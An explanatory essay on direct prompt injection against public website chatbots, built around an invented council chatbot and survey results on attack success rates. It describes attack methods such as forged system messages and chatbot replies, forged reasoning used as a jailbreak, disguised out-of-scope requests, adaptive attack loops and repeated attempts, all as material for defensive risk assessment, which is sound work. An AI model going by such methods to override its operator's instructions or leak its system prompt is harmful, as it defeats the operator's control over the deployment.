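# Prompt injection in public chatbots, and how much remaining risk is acceptable

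## What direct prompt injection is and why it cannot be fully removed

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The attacker writes something that makes the model depart from the instructions of the organisation running it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing into the chatbot. The attack takes no programming skill or special access, so anyone who can open a public chatbot can try it. Developers know several ways to make it harder, but none stops it completely, and there are good reasons to think that none will while language models work as they do now. An organisation that puts a chatbot on its website therefore has to decide how much of the risk to accept.

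### What the model receives

Suppose a council has a chatbot on its website, and a resident asks it about garden waste. The resident sees a box with one question in it. The model receives a longer text, which the council's software assembles first. (This council is invented, but the arrangement is the usual one.)

| Part of the text | Who wrote it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The council's digital team | You are the assistant on the council's website. Answer only questions about council services, using only the pages supplied. Do not give legal advice. If the pages do not hold the answer, give the contact centre's phone number. |
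| Retrieved page | The council's waste team | Garden waste. We empty brown bins every second week from March to November. The service costs £52 a year. You can join at any time. |
| User's message | The resident | Do I have to pay for the brown bin, and how often do you come? |

The council is the operator here, meaning the organisation that deploys the chatbot and is responsible for it, as distinct from the company that made the model. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's message. The page in the middle row comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means finding relevant documents and having the model answer from them. In a longer conversation, the text also includes the earlier questions and answers. Some chatbots have tools, which are functions they can call to look up an order or change a record, and the results are added to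 the text.

The model uses all this text to predict one token, adds that token to the end, and repeats the process until it has produced an answer about brown bins. It receives the council's instructions and the resident's message as a single sequence of tokens.

The resident could have typed anything into the third row. Asking for a limerick about the mayor would be an out-of-scope request, meaning one outside the purpose the operator set for the chatbot, whether or not it is harmful. Sometimes the chatbot complies with a plain request. A more determined visitor adds text meant to override the first row, such as a false announcement that the council has changed its rules, or a story in which the rules do not apply. Testers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of such attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal.

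### Who attacks whom

In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the chatbot reads, such as a web page or a product review, and the victim may be the user, the operator or both. A jailbreak is input that makes a model break its maker's safety rules, such as a rule against helping to synthesise drugs.

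*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of ready-made chatbot plugins on more than 10,000 websites, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by the parties involved. Prompt injection involves the model's maker, the operator, and an untrusted user or outside source, whereas a jailbreak involves only the maker and the user. The distinction matters for a council because a chatbot that does a visitor's programming homework breaks its operator's rules but none of its maker's. The maker has no reason to train its model to refuse programming homework, which most of its customers want it to do.

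Official documents do not use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" consistently. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on prompt risks, updated in March 2026, describes prompt injection as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to data or behaviour, and jailbreaking as a broader attempt to bypass a model's ethical constraints. A few paragraphs later it describes jailbreaking as "gaining access to the model's internal workings", which is different and not what most jailbreakers want. Public bodies also often write "jailbreak" when they mean direct prompt injection, so when a department reports that testers tried to jailbreak its chatbot, it is worth checking whose rules the testers were trying to break.

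### Where the name comes from

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to print a joke instead, and it did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks, but the model printed the joke again. A day after the first examples appeared, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that it was a security flaw rather than a curiosity, because companies were already building products that combined users' text with their own instructions. The security company Preamble had reported the same weakness to OpenAI that May as "command injection", according to an encyclopedia article on the PrivacyTools wiki.

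Twitter users soon got a recruitment start-up's bot to publish its own instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president. The bot replied to anyone who mentioned remote work.

Prompt injection ranks first in the best-known list of LLM security risks, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). The current edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out in August and draws on hundreds of experts and thousands of recorded incidents, but prompt injection owes its first place to the experts' judgment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that it would miss the top ten if OWASP ranked by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend heavily against the attack, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if most successful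 injections did little damage and went unreported. Although the ranking is good evidence that practitioners worry about prompt injection, it is weak evidence of how often the attack does harm.

### The fix that worked for databases

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A careless website inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by another command, the quotation mark ends the data early and the database runs the visitor's command.

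Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. They write the command with a gap in it, as in `select * from users where username = ?`, and send the visitor's text separately. The database treats only what the programmer wrote as the command, so the visitor's text can only fill the gap as a value, even if it looks like a command, and nobody has to recognise an attack.

Willison hoped language models could separate instructions from data in the same way. One OpenAI model of the time already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, but text in the input could still override the instruction. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought such "parameterised prompts" would be extremely difficult,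 if not impossible, to build on the existing architecture.

A separate slot in the interface does not create a boundary inside the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a database handles instructions and data differently, while an LLM predicts the next token from all the text so far. The council's instruction to answer only questions on council services works because a trained model usually continues such a text with an answer that fits the instruction. A visitor's sentence can influence the answer for the same reason. No separate component sorts commands from content before the prediction starts, so there is nowhere to fit an equivalent of the parameterised query.

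### The confused deputy

David C advises treating the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection. The phrase adapts an old idea in computer security.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

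Hardy concluded that the code that wrote the output was correct. The problem was that the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and no way to specify which authority it was using for a given request. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have helped much, since there were other sensitive files and there would be more. The first repair was a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which work like keys. Each one identifies a single file and carries the right to write to it. A customer can give the compiler a key to the customer's own output file, but can't give it a key to the billing file without having one.

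Like the compiler, a chatbot has authority from its operator and takes requests from strangers. That authority may include access to records, or it may only be the right to speak on the council's website. David C says the difference is that programmers could repair the compiler, because each write was a separate operation to which they could attach an authority. An LLM processes the operator's and the user's instructions together, and nothing in its output marks whose instructions it followed. Operators should therefore try to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and should distrust products that promise to "stop" it.

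In some passages, David C calls it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent these attacks, while in another he writes that the risk can't be mitigated. The weaker claim is easier to defend because the stronger one depends on what future models look like.

### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

In the council example, the software puts special markers around each part of the text to show its role: system, user, the model's own earlier output, or the result of a tool. On their own, these markers are only more tokens, so developers have to train the model to treat the text between them differently according to its role.

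In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. They used two kinds of training examples. For instructions that agree with the higher level, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the levels and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top. For instructions that conflict with the higher level, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. The method made GPT-3.5 Turbo considerably more robust, even to jailbreaks, which were not in the training data.

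Why not simply train a model never to follow instructions from a user? Wallace and colleagues considered this, and for some tasks it is right. A program that only summarises text should summarise it whatever the text contains. But a chatbot exists to do what its users ask. The resident who wants the answer about bins in Polish is giving an instruction, and a good one. Push the training too far and the model starts to produce false refusals, in which the chatbot or its guardrails reject an honest, in-scope request. (A guardrail is a check on the user's message or the model's answer that can block it.)

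OpenAI has since added a level for developers. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order as system, developer, user, tool, and state the rule exactly. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies. Go through the roles from the top, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that role i would accept. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

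A request for Polish narrows the set to replies about bins in Polish. The council doesn't allow limericks about the mayor, so a request for one leaves the set unchanged.

This rule is hard to fault as a specification, but the model does not execute it. Training makes the model more likely to obey the rule in the kinds of conflict that the training covered, and a visitor can look for other kinds. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that when a separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can use an optimiser to search for inputs on which it fails. Even without an optimiser, repeated attempts improve the attacker's chances. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%.

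There is also some evidence about what goes wrong inside the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles, then trained simple classifiers to recover the role from the model's internal activity. Because the text was identical, the classifiers could learn only from the markers' effect on that activity. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening that included some of the model's reasoning, the working-out that many models produce before they answer. The reasoning passages scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers labelled everything as the user's. In this test, the scores depended almost entirely on the style of the text rather than on its markers.

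This makes an attack possible, which Ye and colleagues tested on six OpenAI models from 2025. They took harmful requests that the models almost always refused and added forged reasoning written in the model's own style. About 60% of the requests then succeeded. When they rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but change the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. These were jailbreaks, and the internal measurements cover only four open models of moderate size, so the numbers do not carry over to a council's chatbot. Another finding is more relevant to operators. Text registered less strongly as "system" the further it was from the beginning, however it was marked, which may be why long system prompts become less effective.

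A message's role label can also be false before the model receives it. Eight of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined accept the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it, so a visitor can forge a message with the operator's system role. Hierarchy training doesn't help here, because the model is correctly following the hierarchy when it defers to the forged system message.

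### Will better training close the gap?

The most serious objection to the NCSC's position is that training keeps improving. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that wrote attacks, tested them on the current version and revised them based on the results. A short program scored each reply, so persuasive wording could not influence the score. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human red teamers (people authorised to make a system fail to find its weaknesses) who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Ordinary chat performance fell slightly, with the share of wins in comparisons against an older OpenAI model dropping from 71% to 66%.

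That is a large improvement, and it matters more to an operator choosing a model than any argument about what is possible in principle. But nearly 12% of the human attacks still succeed, and not every operator gets a model this well trained. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions of different rank. Overall compliance with the higher-ranking instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Where a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, average compliance was 84.6%, and models did worst at obeying limits on which tools they may call. An operator therefore cannot infer how well a model will follow an instruction hierarchy from the fact that its maker trained it on one.

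Researchers also keep finding new gaps. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that models with hierarchy training can still give the user's request more internal weight than the system prompt that forbids it. In October 2026, two and a half years after the original proposal, *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) reported that the existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no examples of conflicts in which the two instructions set different goals. That sounds like the plainest case of all, in which a chatbot has one job and a visitor wants it to do another. Adding such examples improved adherence, including on tasks outside the training, which can fairly be called progress.

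### Could a different design separate the two?

Perhaps training is the wrong place to look, and the boundary has to go into the architecture. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that nothing less will do. Current models turn every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by one shared method, so the word "answer" gets the same embedding whether the council or the visitor wrote it. Now imagine the best possible observer, who inspects the model's internal representations and guesses whether each came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two are equally common, the observer's error rate is

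½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of representation have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the observer is wrong 1% of the time. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap at all. Pant and colleagues add that no finite training set can cover the endless ways of encoding the same request, and conclude that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention.

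The proof supports less than its conclusion suggests. For the deeper layers, where context has already altered the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. They also show only that one specific property is unattainable, namely that the model's decisions to refuse or to call a tool never change merely because someone encodes the same request differently. The theorem does not cover a visitor who persuades the chatbot in plain English, because that changes the meaning of the request. It also concerns guarantees, so it does not establish how often attacks succeed. Its most useful part may be the list of designs to which it does not apply: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention (the step in which a model combines information across tokens) that structurally blocks untrusted text from control decisions, and ordinary software outside the model that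 decides which actions to allow.

Researchers have partly separated instructions from data. StruQ, which *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) reviews, puts them into separate channels and relies on a model specially trained to obey only the instruction channel. An operator who rents a model over the internet usually cannot retrain it in this way. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so the same word has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. This is a much better label because users cannot forge it by typing, but the model's later layers can still act on the labelled text.

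The results fit that description. Across six small models with no safety training, the rotation cut the average success rate of indirect attacks on one test from 14.7% to 4.9%. It lowered the success rate of direct attacks by 8.6, 9.4 and 2.7 percentage points on three tests and made no difference on a fourth. On the first of these four tests, between 22% and 46% of direct attacks still worked, depending on the model.

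That difference between indirect and direct attacks probably comes partly from the problem rather than the method. An email or a web page is data, and a system can mark it as such before the model starts. A chatbot user's message can contain both a request the model should follow and an attack it should resist, sometimes in the same sentence, so it doesn't belong in either an instruction channel or a data channel. Zverev and colleagues restrict their work to single exchanges in which the roles are known beforehand, and they exclude general-purpose chatbots. Even for documents, separating instructions from data would not fully solve the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this separation as an open research problem and notes that hostile data can still corrupt what a model passes to its tools, even if the model follows no instruction in that data.

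So direct injection cannot be fully removed from the models that operators can buy today, and this research gives no assurance that any chatbot will be free of it. Whether a later design could remove it is an open question.

### People fall for tricks too

A blog comment on Willison's posts, also titled *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3*, compared the attack to social engineering, in which a caller tricks call-centre staff into giving away a customer's details. Training does not make staff immune either, and companies keep call centres open despite the remaining risk.

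This comparison with staff is a good reply to anyone who thinks a risk is unacceptable because it cannot be removed. It is also consistent with the NCSC's advice, which is close to what a sensible manager does with staff: assume that somebody will eventually fool them, and limit what they can hand over when it happens. Chatbots differ from staff in ways that can make the risk higher or lower. A clerk may grow suspicious at the third strange call, while a visitor can keep rephrasing a request to a chatbot, and wording that works once may work for everyone who copies it. But a clerk can usually open customer records, while a chatbot that only answers questions from public web pages has no access to them.

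### Residual risk and who owns it

Residual risk is the risk left after all chosen defences are in place. David C wants security teams and risk owners to understand that prompt injection will always be part of it. A risk owner is the named person who decides, on the organisation's behalf, whether to accept a residual risk. If they refuse it, an LLM may be the wrong tool for the job.

In the council's case, the risk owner might be the head of digital services. The model's supplier cannot decide how much risk is acceptable, because it does not know what the chatbot is for or how the council would be harmed if it misbehaved. The developers can report how many attacks succeeded in testing, but they do not have the authority to decide how many are too many. The risk owner needs to understand both the test results and the possible harm to the council, and has to sign off knowing that a visitor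 will eventually get the chatbot to produce the limerick.

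## How often attacks on public chatbots succeed

Published success rates for prompt injection range from about 0.01% to 100%. These figures don't contradict each other, because testers attack different models, under different system prompts and with different amounts of effort. Some also count each attempt separately, while others count a whole series of attempts as one. Most of the figures for the newest models are for indirect injection against agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. A chatbot that uses a council's own pages to answer questions mainly faces direct injection.

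### Chatbots on ordinary websites

The evidence closest to the council's situation comes from Kaya and colleagues, who studied chatbots that organisations, mostly small ones, had added to their websites with ready-made plugins. They searched an August 2024 snapshot of the web for traces of 17 plugins and found them on 10,417 sites, including those of local governments, universities and charities. By April 2025 the count was 17,474. Of 200 sites that the researchers checked by hand, only 125 had a chatbot that answered.

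Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, had the flaw mentioned earlier, which lets a visitor forge messages. The web's basic protocol keeps no memory between requests, so these plugins had the browser send back the earlier messages each time and accepted them without checking. A visitor could edit the request to forge earlier chatbot replies and, with seven of the eight plugins, system messages too. The operator was unlikely to notice, because the forged messages did not appear in any of the plugins' dashboards.

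Kaya and colleagues tried to get chatbots to reveal their system prompts on 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking directly worked on 1% of the sites, while adding a forged system message worked on 56% and adding a forged chatbot reply worked on 55%. Altogether, 219 of the 300 chatbots revealed their prompts. The researchers did not have the real prompts for comparison, so they counted a reply as a success if it contained at least three sentences that read like a system prompt. The 1% figure is a poor guide to how often attacks typed into the chat box succeed, because the visitor in that test did not try to persuade the chatbot.

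According to the extracted prompts, 97% of these operators had told their chatbots to refuse questions outside their scope. To test how well such instructions work, Kaya and colleagues built a similar chatbot in the laboratory. It sold water bottles and drew on 35 real product pages. They ran it on each of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The attacker had three goals: to extract the system prompt, to make the chatbot write a short Python program, and to make it misuse a tool that posts notifications to the company's internal Slack channels. The last counted as a success if the chatbot posted the attacker's link to a company-wide channel.

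The study compared three system prompts modelled on those on the live sites. The "insecure" prompt gave the chatbot a role but no firm limits. The "hardened" prompt forbade tasks outside that role, and a third version also explicitly forbade coding. Each combination of model, prompt and attack ran ten times. The table shows the average share of runs in which the attack worked.

| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Typed as the user | Forged chatbot reply | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) |
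|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Insecure | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| | Hardened | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| | Hardened, coding forbidden | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Write code | Insecure | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| | Hardened | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| | Hardened, coding forbidden | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Insecure | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| | Hardened | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| | Hardened, coding forbidden | 37% | 71% | 60% |

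An operator whose software handles the conversation properly needs only the column for typed attacks. There, adding a couple of sentences to the system prompt cut the coding attack's success rate from 10% to zero. (Kaya and colleagues put the first figure at roughly 20% in their text, but their results average 10%.) The same sentences did not protect the tool. The plugin kept its rules for using the tool in a separate block of instructions, which those sentences left unchanged. When the researchers had a language model rewrite that block to forbid changes to the tool's settings, success rates fell by 40–75%.

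The average for the tool attack combines very different results for different suppliers. Typed attacks worked in all 90 runs on Google's models and in two of 150 on OpenAI's. But only OpenAI's models could receive a forged system message, because the other suppliers accept just one, at the top. Kaya and colleagues say that forging makes attacks three to eight times as successful, but the gain depends heavily on the goal and the prompt. Against a hardened prompt, the typed coding attack never worked, while the forged versions often did.

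The zeros are weak evidence on their own, because an attack that worked a quarter of the time would still fail in all ten runs about 6% of the time. Pooling the 11 models gives stronger evidence, with 110 runs, but they all used the same wording. Kaya and colleagues drafted five versions for each goal and kept the most effective, and they did not search for an attack suited to each prompt. Their numbers are a fair guide to what a casual visitor with a copied attack could do in 2025, but a persistent visitor would do better against the same models.

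The researchers reported the forgery flaw to all eight plugin developers in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The developer of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, moved the conversation history onto its own servers. By December it had also adopted stricter default prompts that forbid coding, probably because customers had reported such abuse. The developer of the second most popular plugin replied that some workflows rely on modifying messages, which made the fix "a delicate balance". That plugin remained vulnerable but began logging a warning when it detected a forgery. The paper records no fix for this flaw from the other six developers.

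### Keeping a chatbot to its subject

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used thousands of requests to test whether chatbots stay within their scope, which is a broader test than a single request for Python code. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose chatbots, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each prompt listed what the chatbot should do and what it must refuse, with rules for resisting injection and a stock reply for out-of-scope requests.

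Each chatbot received 50 questions that it should answer and 3,351 questions unrelated to its job, taken from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It also received the same exam questions after another language model had rewritten them to look like its normal business. For the council's chatbot, that might mean an algebra problem presented as a query about the brown-bin charge. The rewritten questions are a mild form of direct prompt injection, generated automatically and each tried only once.

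The score combines two rates. Let A be the percentage of in-scope questions that the chatbot accepts, and let R be the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised out-of-scope questions. The score is their harmonic mean:

S = 2AR / (A + R)

For GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, A was 99.32. It refused 80.42% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 35.82% of the disguised ones, so

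R = (80.42 + 35.82) / 2 = 58.12

S = (2 × 99.32 × 58.12) / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33.

An ordinary average of A and R would be 78.72. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two rates, and it is zero for a chatbot that answers everything or refuses everything.

This model scored 73 but answered nearly two-thirds of the disguised questions. The other downloadable models had the same weakness. Across the 12 in the main comparison, the average refusal rate in English fell from 69.7% for plain questions to 25.8% for disguised ones, a drop of 43.9 percentage points. The drop was 30.9 points in Chinese and 25.4 in Hindi.

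The models that companies sell only as a service did better at the top of the range:

| Model | Score | In-scope questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised out-of-scope questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% |
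| GPT-4o mini | 77.07 | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% |

The bottom three are small models, which appeal to operators of busy public chatbots because they cost less to run. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite let most of the disguised questions through. GPT-4o mini caught nearly all of them but also turned away more than a third of honest users. Claude 3.5 Haiku, oddly, answered 92% of the undisguised questions. Size and reasoning are also poor guides to a model's score. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3, with 30 and 32 billion parameters and both set to reason before answering, scored 88.64 and 34.17.

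Lei and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that a chatbot that answers a forbidden but harmless question has "fundamentally lost control". A model might answer an algebra question because doing so is harmless, but still refuse something its operator cares about, such as giving legal advice. The test can't distinguish that model from one that would do both. But the test is somewhat lenient as a measure of resistance, because each question was rewritten only once and the rewriting model couldn't try again after a refusal. With further rewriting, Lei and colleagues got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer out-of-scope questions too.

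They also tested a simple remedy, a short reminder after the user's message that refers the model back to its system prompt. It raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.3 70B from 53.92 to 94.99. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals of disguised questions rose from 37% to 94%, but acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 97% to 57%, and the overall score dropped. A test consisting entirely of attacks would have shown only the rise in refusals. Llama's gain might also be smaller against disguised questions rewritten to get round the reminder, which nobody tried.

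### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

In a fixed test, the defender has already seen the attacks, or others like them, and the attacker has never seen the defence. On a live website, the attack is often new to the defender, and the visitor can learn about the defence by reading a refusal and rewording the request.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

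All the methods follow the same loop. The attacker tries a batch of candidate texts, sees how close each comes to working, and uses the results to write the next batch. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the best candidates so far. Another version trains a language model by rewarding it for successful attacks. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

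Two of the defences adjust the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The attack success rate was as low as 1% on a standard fixed test, but the adaptive search raised it to over 95% for both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ, the two-channel design mentioned earlier, failed in every case the team tried. Attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors, which screen text for signs of an attack, and 71% of the time against the fourth.

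The original results were so good because researchers tend to build a defence with known attacks in mind and then test it on similar ones. Suppose the council's developers take 200 attacks from a public list, adjust the chatbot until it resists them all, and report an attack success rate of zero. The figure is accurate for those 200 attacks, but the risk owner can learn almost nothing from it about the next one, which a visitor will write after watching the first few fail. According to Nasr and colleagues, defences supported only by near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

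The study does not show that 90% of attacks on a public chatbot succeed. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and its attacks on the detectors used their confidence scores, which a website visitor would not normally see. It tested whether each defence could be broken, and left measuring the resources required to later work. The injection tests mostly put hostile instructions in material the model was processing, so the results apply more to indirect attacks than to those a visitor types into a chatbot. The study is still a good reason to ask whether the attackers behind any low success rate could try again after seeing how the defence responded.

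### Results for current models

Models have improved a great deal since those studies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives separate results for direct and indirect attacks. In the direct tests, a user tries to override instructions from the system or the developer, which is the problem the council faces. About 0.01% of these attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with about 0.05% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

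| Model | Type of attack | What the figure counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | Average over automated attacks | About 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct | Average over automated attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | Average over automated attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect | Average over automated attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | At least one success in 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% |
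| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect | At least one success in 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |

The direct results are the most encouraging in this section for an operator who can afford such a model, but the test resembles Astra's training. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, and OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train Astra. This overlap matters even if GPT-Red is far more inventive than a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI describes the direct test as saturated, meaning that it has become too easy to measure further progress. A human visitor with an unusual idea might succeed more often than one time in 10,000, and this test can't measure how much more often.

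Cheaper models are more vulnerable to attack. OpenAI's breakdown of the GPT-5-Mini experiment described earlier includes an internal test in which the user's request conflicts with the developer's instructions. The original model handled 83% of cases correctly, and the version with extra training handled 95%. A 5% failure rate is good by 2025 standards, but it is hundreds of times the rate reported for Astra. The two tests are different, so the ratio is only a rough indication. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a supplier's best published figure applies to the model it is renting.

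Nearly everything else published in 2026 concerns indirect attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs a recurring public contest built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Participants try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the contest between late 2025 and August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) gives results from a large contest of this kind.

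*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people in that contest made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contests avoid the main weakness of a fixed test because they draw motivated people who adapt as they go. But the rate per attempt also includes everyone's early failures and half-serious guesses, which makes a model look safer than it would against the best contestants alone.

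Automated attackers have also improved relative to human ones. Nasr and colleagues found that, on a selected set of scenarios, their human participants collectively always succeeded, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had broken GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in an indirect-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red teamers. An attacker with such a tool would need little skill or patience.

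Few attackers have a model as strong as GPT-Red, which is internal to OpenAI, and the published alternatives are much weaker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested two of them on leading models, and neither succeeded once. Both tools learn from their successful attacks, so they had nothing to learn from. If an operator tests a chatbot with a public tool and no attack succeeds, the result may therefore reflect the tool's weakness more than the chatbot's security.

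### What repeated attempts do

A visitor to a public chatbot can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That leaves the 63% chance of at least one success given in the previous section. The attacker reaches a 50% chance after 69 attempts, perhaps an afternoon's typing. At Astra's 0.01%, a hundred attempts give a 1% chance, and a 50% chance takes nearly 7,000 attempts. By this formula, a very low success rate per attempt puts success beyond most people attacking by hand, even though the risk never reaches zero.

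Real attempts don't follow the formula closely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test of indirect injection that used only very strong attacks. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Both sets of results include the success rate for one attempt, so they can be compared with what the formula predicts for many.

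| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

Passing a 78% success rate against Opus 4.6 took many more attempts than the eight the formula predicts. With safeguards switched on, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

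The main reason is probably that some targets are much harder than others. In an extreme case, a chatbot has 100 rules, of which five always fail under attack and the rest never do. One attempt on a rule chosen at random has a 5% chance of success. A hundred attempts on that same rule also have a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas the formula gives 99%. Real rules are less clear-cut, but the formula still overestimates the chance of success whenever p varies between targets, because extra attempts are unnecessary on the easy ones and achieve little on the hard ones. Repeating much the same wording has a similar effect, because an attack that failed once will probably fail again.

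Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Each refusal can show the visitor what to change, and the chatbot can also become less likely to refuse as a conversation goes on. Lei and colleagues first gave their human-resources chatbot a disguised question that it was known to answer, then asked it another out-of-scope question. Running on Llama-3.3 70B, the chatbot refused 68.92% of disguised questions in fresh conversations but only 2.79% immediately after answering one. Refusals of plain out-of-scope questions fell from 99.60% to 52.99%. With Qwen-3 30B, refusals of disguised questions fell less, from 94.89% to 69.54%. All five models in this experiment were downloadable, so it is uncertain how far the strongest commercial models share the problem.

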